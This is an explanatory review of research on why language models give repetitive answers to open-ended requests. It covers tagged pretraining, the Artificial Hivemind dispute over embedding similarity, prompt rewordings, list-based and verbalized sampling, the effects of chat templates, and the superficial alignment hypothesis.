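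Karouzos and colleagues also suggest reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. Their results only weakly support this, since RLVR without the penalty restored 4 points of variety in the Think line but removed 5 in the Instruct line.

Springer and colleagues have tested a more ambitious remedy, which separates choosing a subject from writing the answer. They use a language model to label passages of pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters. These "annotations" are not judgements of answers. During pretraining, the new model learns to produce the tags and then the matching text. During SFT, the researchers show it tags for each example answer but exclude nearly all of its errors on the tags from training. The model therefore learns how to write a good answer on a given subject while largely keeping the wide range of subjects it learned in pretraining.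 Given a prompt, it first generates tags and then writes an answer to match.

In one example, the ordinary model began a story with a young girl named Alice whose heart was as vast as the ocean. The tagged model first generated a location, Baghdad, and a character, Mir Hussein, then wrote a story around them.

The researchers measured the variety of stories by the entropy of features such as setting and genre. For models with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 for the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the entropy lost in ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was 62.3% with the tags and 62.4% without them.

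The method needs tags from the start of pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only at the SFT stage, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT, so developers can't use the method to repair an existing model. The experiments stopped after SFT, so they don't show how much of the extra variety would remain after DPO or RLHF.

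## The Artificial Hivemind dispute: whether prompting can restore variety

Springer and colleagues' remedy requires pretraining a new model, which few organisations can afford, whereas anyone can change a prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that dozens of models gave similar answers to open-ended questions, and concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) rechecked the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and disagreed. Both teams found that models repeat themselves, but they differ over how much of the measured similarity is a problem and whether prompting can reduce it.

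### Fifty answers each from more than 70 models

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from real conversations in WildChat. They used GPT-4o to help pick out 26,070 that allow many good answers, such as requests for a story, a motto or a product description. They then chose 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models.

They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For two answers with lists a and b,

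similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Answers to two different questions usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But when one model answered the same question 50 times, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

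In the paper's best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers seemed to form just two groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues also looked for a possible cause in reward models. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally. A reward model that scores equally popular answers differently would train a language model to favour one of them, much as typicality bias does. Some of the weaker match is a statistical effect, though, because narrowing the range of ratings weakens almost any correlation.

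Jiang and colleagues tested whether users could fix the problem with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. It discards tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one, which allows a higher temperature without producing nonsense. They report that 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", partly because users shouldn't have to choose a sampling method themselves.

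The 61% may be less discouraging than it sounds. The text describes it as a share of answer pairs, but the chart seems to show averages per question, like the 79% from ordinary sampling. If so, min-p at a high temperature reduced the share of very similar sets of answers by 18 points.

The study tested finished assistants, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from preference fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues say that the cause remains unclear and that they plan to test base models.

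### One river and many smaller images

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked the claim about two groups. They asked 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, collecting 50 answers from each model on each topic. They also obtained the original answers from 43 of the models in the first study.

A two-dimensional map of these embeddings is misleading because it captures only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. When the researchers grouped the newer models' answers using the full embeddings, three methods all found more than two groups. The number of groups ranged from 4 to 52 across the topics and depended heavily on the method and its settings, so it is a poor measure of how many ideas there were.

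They therefore had Claude Fable 5 read each answer about time and label what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers, followed by a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%). These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers, and a weaver in only 3.3%.

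The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the correction makes the answers look more uniform, because one image dominates instead of two. Among the 12 topics, the newer models' answers also varied least about time, by the original study's own measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the less common images matter because they show models can already produce alternatives, which a prompt might bring out. But 26 of the 37 images appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The effective number of images in these answers was 1.9, so they were about as varied as if they had used two images equally often. This suggests that asking for a list may bring out ideas that never appear in repeated single answers.

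### How similar are two different ideas?

Another objection in the reanalysis is that answers to different questions are a poor baseline for interpreting a similarity of 0.8. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject, a language and usually a format, so two people's answers about time would also score well above 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs using Claude's labels for 15 questions and automatic grouping of embeddings for 50. The typical similarity was 0.70 with the first method and 0.72 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8 despite expressing different ideas.

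This compresses the scale. For example, suppose two answers with different ideas score 0.70 and two with the same idea score 0.85 (the second number is invented). If a model spreads its answers evenly over ten ideas, two answers share an idea 10% of the time and the average similarity is about 0.72. If it gives one idea 80% of the time and never repeats any other, the average is about 0.80. If it always gives the same idea, the average is 0.85. In this example, going from ten equally common ideas to just one raises the average only from about 0.72 to 0.85.

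This doesn't explain the whole effect. The original study's 61% is two to three times the share of different-idea pairs that scored above 0.8, though the ratio is only approximate if the 61% refers to per-question averages. The newer models had an average similarity of 0.805 among their own answers, which agrees with the first study and gives no sign that the problem had disappeared in newer models.

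Neither study compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so people might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that most submissions came from language models. We therefore know that models often repeat themselves, but not whether they do so more than a comparable group of people.

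### Five ways to ask for something different

The first study's argument for changing training has a clear gap, because the failure of one sampling method, min-p, doesn't show whether prompting would work. It's also doubtful that min-p was a good test, since an earlier reanalysis by Schaeffer and others found that it had no advantage in variety or quality in the human evaluations its own developers published.

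Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, chosen before they saw any results, of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic. In one, they only added the word "creative". In three others, they asked the model to avoid clichés, to draw on an unexpected domain, or to write as a poet known for startling imagery. In the last, they told it to consider what most language models would say and then do something else.

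All five rewordings increased variety on most embedding-based measures. One of these measures, effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers differ. The table compares the plain request with the rewordings that had the largest effects.

| Measure | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, answers from all 15 models | 43.7 | 120.2 |
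| Share of the most common idea, among classifiable answers | 48% | 34–35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Answers that the labelling model could not classify | 20% | 39–45% |

The most common idea became somewhat less dominant, but the number of ideas rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. With only 12 topics, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. The labels are also less reliable for the reworded prompts, because the labelling model couldn't assign a clear idea to about two in five answers. Some of those answers may be the most original, and others may be vague. Much of the rise in effective rank could come from more varied wording, and the researchers didn't measure the quality of the answers.

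Other evidence is also mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the benchmark NoveltyBench, on which a system prompt asking for novelty helped only slightly. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, finds that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety, and suggests that the root causes probably lie in alignment training.

### What remains of each position

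Jiang and colleagues were right that models often give the same answer under the default prompt, and the reanalysis confirms this with newer models. Plainly asking for something original reduces the repetition, but there is little evidence that it adds many new ideas. Jiang and colleagues' concern about users is also partly justified, since most people won't write a special prompt for every request. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can put such instructions in the system prompt. But an instruction to avoid the obvious answer would be unwelcome when someone wants a factual answer.

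Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the first study gave no evidence that changing training would help, but other researchers have since found some. Springer and colleagues used tags to recover most of the variety lost in SFT. Skobelev and colleagues trained models on real people's answers, which brought the variety of the models' survey answers close to human levels.

Developers also want variety during training, because reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the better of its attempts at a problem, and attempts that are all variations on the same solution leave little difference to reward. *PRISM* (2026), a training method unrelated to the PRISM dataset of human ratings, aims to let a model produce varied answers on demand. In mathematics and code, starting reinforcement learning from a model trained with *PRISM* kept attempts more varied than starting from a standard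 SFT model.

### Asking for several answers at once

Another approach is to ask for several answers in one reply. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, also asks the model to state how probable each answer is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then picks one of the five at random, weighted by the stated probabilities.

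The idea is that training has made one joke by far the most likely reply to a request for a joke. The most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list, and a list of five identical jokes would be a bad answer, so the model has to include less likely jokes. This would explain why asking for a list reportedly recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested how much of this benefit comes from the list and how much from the probabilities. Their measure rewards answers that are both good and different:

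diversity coverage = total quality of the different answers / highest possible total

Quality runs from 1 to 10, so 50 answers could earn at most 500 points. A model that gives 25 different answers with an average quality of 4 earns 100 points, or 20% coverage.

They first compared ways of collecting 50 answers to questions from real users. The table shows the average for a model picked at random from 18 open models.

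| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per reply | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers per reply | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| Every answer the model can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for a full list doubled the number of different answers but lowered their quality, and later answers tended to be worse. On another set of questions, answers in full lists were only about a third as long as single ones. A list is therefore better for finding titles or gift ideas than for getting a finished story. The measured drop in quality may partly reflect unfair scoring of unusual answers, since the scores came from one of the reward models whose ratings Jiang and colleagues had found less reliable for answers of similar quality.

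Liu and colleagues then added a request for probabilities. They tested this on Llama 8B and GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, putting the instructions either in the user's message or in a system prompt. The table gives diversity coverage after 50 answers. The simple questions have a fixed set of right answers, such as the days of the week. On the open-ended questions, the highest possible score is 25%, because the researchers measured coverage against 200 perfect answers.

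| Instructions | Llama 8B, simple | GPT-4o, simple | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message: full list | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| User's message: full list with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| System prompt: full list | 72.0% | 68.1% | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| System prompt: full list with probabilities | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The probabilities helped a little in some cases and hurt in others. On open-ended questions, a plain request for a full list did best with both models. This is consistent with the finding that verbalized sampling gives more varied answers than repeatedly asking for one, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the list. A user who wants ideas can ask for every one the model has and ignore its probabilities. Someone who wants a random choice, for example to simulate survey answers, still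 needs the probabilities or another way to decide how often each answer should appear.

Newer and larger models don't necessarily produce more varied lists. When asked for full lists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24 different answers out of 50 and GPT-5.4 gave 27, compared with 43 for an OLMo 2 model with only 1 billion parameters. But their answers averaged 5.0 and 4.7 for quality, compared with 3.0 for the small model's, and all three models had fairly similar diversity coverage.

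Changing models can also help. No single model was best for every question, and choosing the best of the 18 for each one would have raised coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. That requires knowing the best model in advance, and a program that Liu and colleagues trained to predict it reached only 26.3%. Still, models that often give the same first answer can differ in their other answers.

### How the chat template narrows answers

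Some of the sameness comes from the chat template, the special markers around each turn of a chat that users never see. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small assistants the same requests with and without this template. The weights and sampling settings did not change, so any difference came from the format.

Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks, including story completion, everyday questions and book recommendations. On one set of stories, removing the template raised the average difference in meaning between stories from 0.19 to 0.38 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.18 to 0.37 for Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item, it wrote mostly science stories with the template, whereas with the plain request it also wrote many about sport, health and politics.

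The effect doesn't depend on the exact markers. Replacing them with meaningless ones helped only slightly, and even labelling the turns with the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" reduced variety. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that base models converge when a prompt begins like an assistant's reply. The effect also appeared in a version of Tülu 3 that had only been through SFT, so it doesn't require preference fine-tuning.

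Removing the template isn't a general remedy. Ordinary chatbot users can't do it, though people who run open models can. Yun and colleagues also found that performance on GSM8K and IFEval depended on using the same format as in training. Off-topic answers also increase the average difference in meaning, just as new ideas do, so some of the added variety may be useless.

### How deep does the training go?

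If leaving out a few markers restores so much variety, fine-tuning may have changed the model less than its usual answers suggest. Chunting Zhou and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without any preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

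Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got similar results without changing any weights. They put a short instruction and three example answers in the prompt, which made base models roughly competitive with some finished assistants of the time. They also compared base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token and found that the most likely next token was usually the same. Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and warnings.

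But a few tokens can determine the rest of an answer, so agreement on most tokens doesn't prove that the change is small. A reply that begins "I can't" continues very differently from one that begins "Sure". If two models differed at 5% of the tokens in a 200-token answer, they would differ in ten places, and two options at each place would allow 1,024 combinations. In a story, one of those places might determine the main character.

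Some newer results support the hypothesis. Ten refusals made a reasoning model reject most harmful requests, and a single sentence about the user reversed models' apparent political lean. The large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning count against the hypothesis. It is most plausible for light fine-tuning of the kind *LIMA* used, and least plausible for the heavy reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models.

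Training can also be shallow in the sense that it affects only situations like those in the training data. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such a trait might be very hard for a user to remove in an ordinary chat yet be absent when the model does a different sort of task. So a default that resists prompting in one setting isn't necessarily a deep change to the model.

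The effects of training aren't always narrow. The extra documents in *Alignment Pretraining* also improved the model's choices on questions from sources those documents didn't cover. But that experiment changed pretraining and measured choices rather than variety. Nobody has shown that the same approach would produce an assistant whose stories stay varied in every setting.
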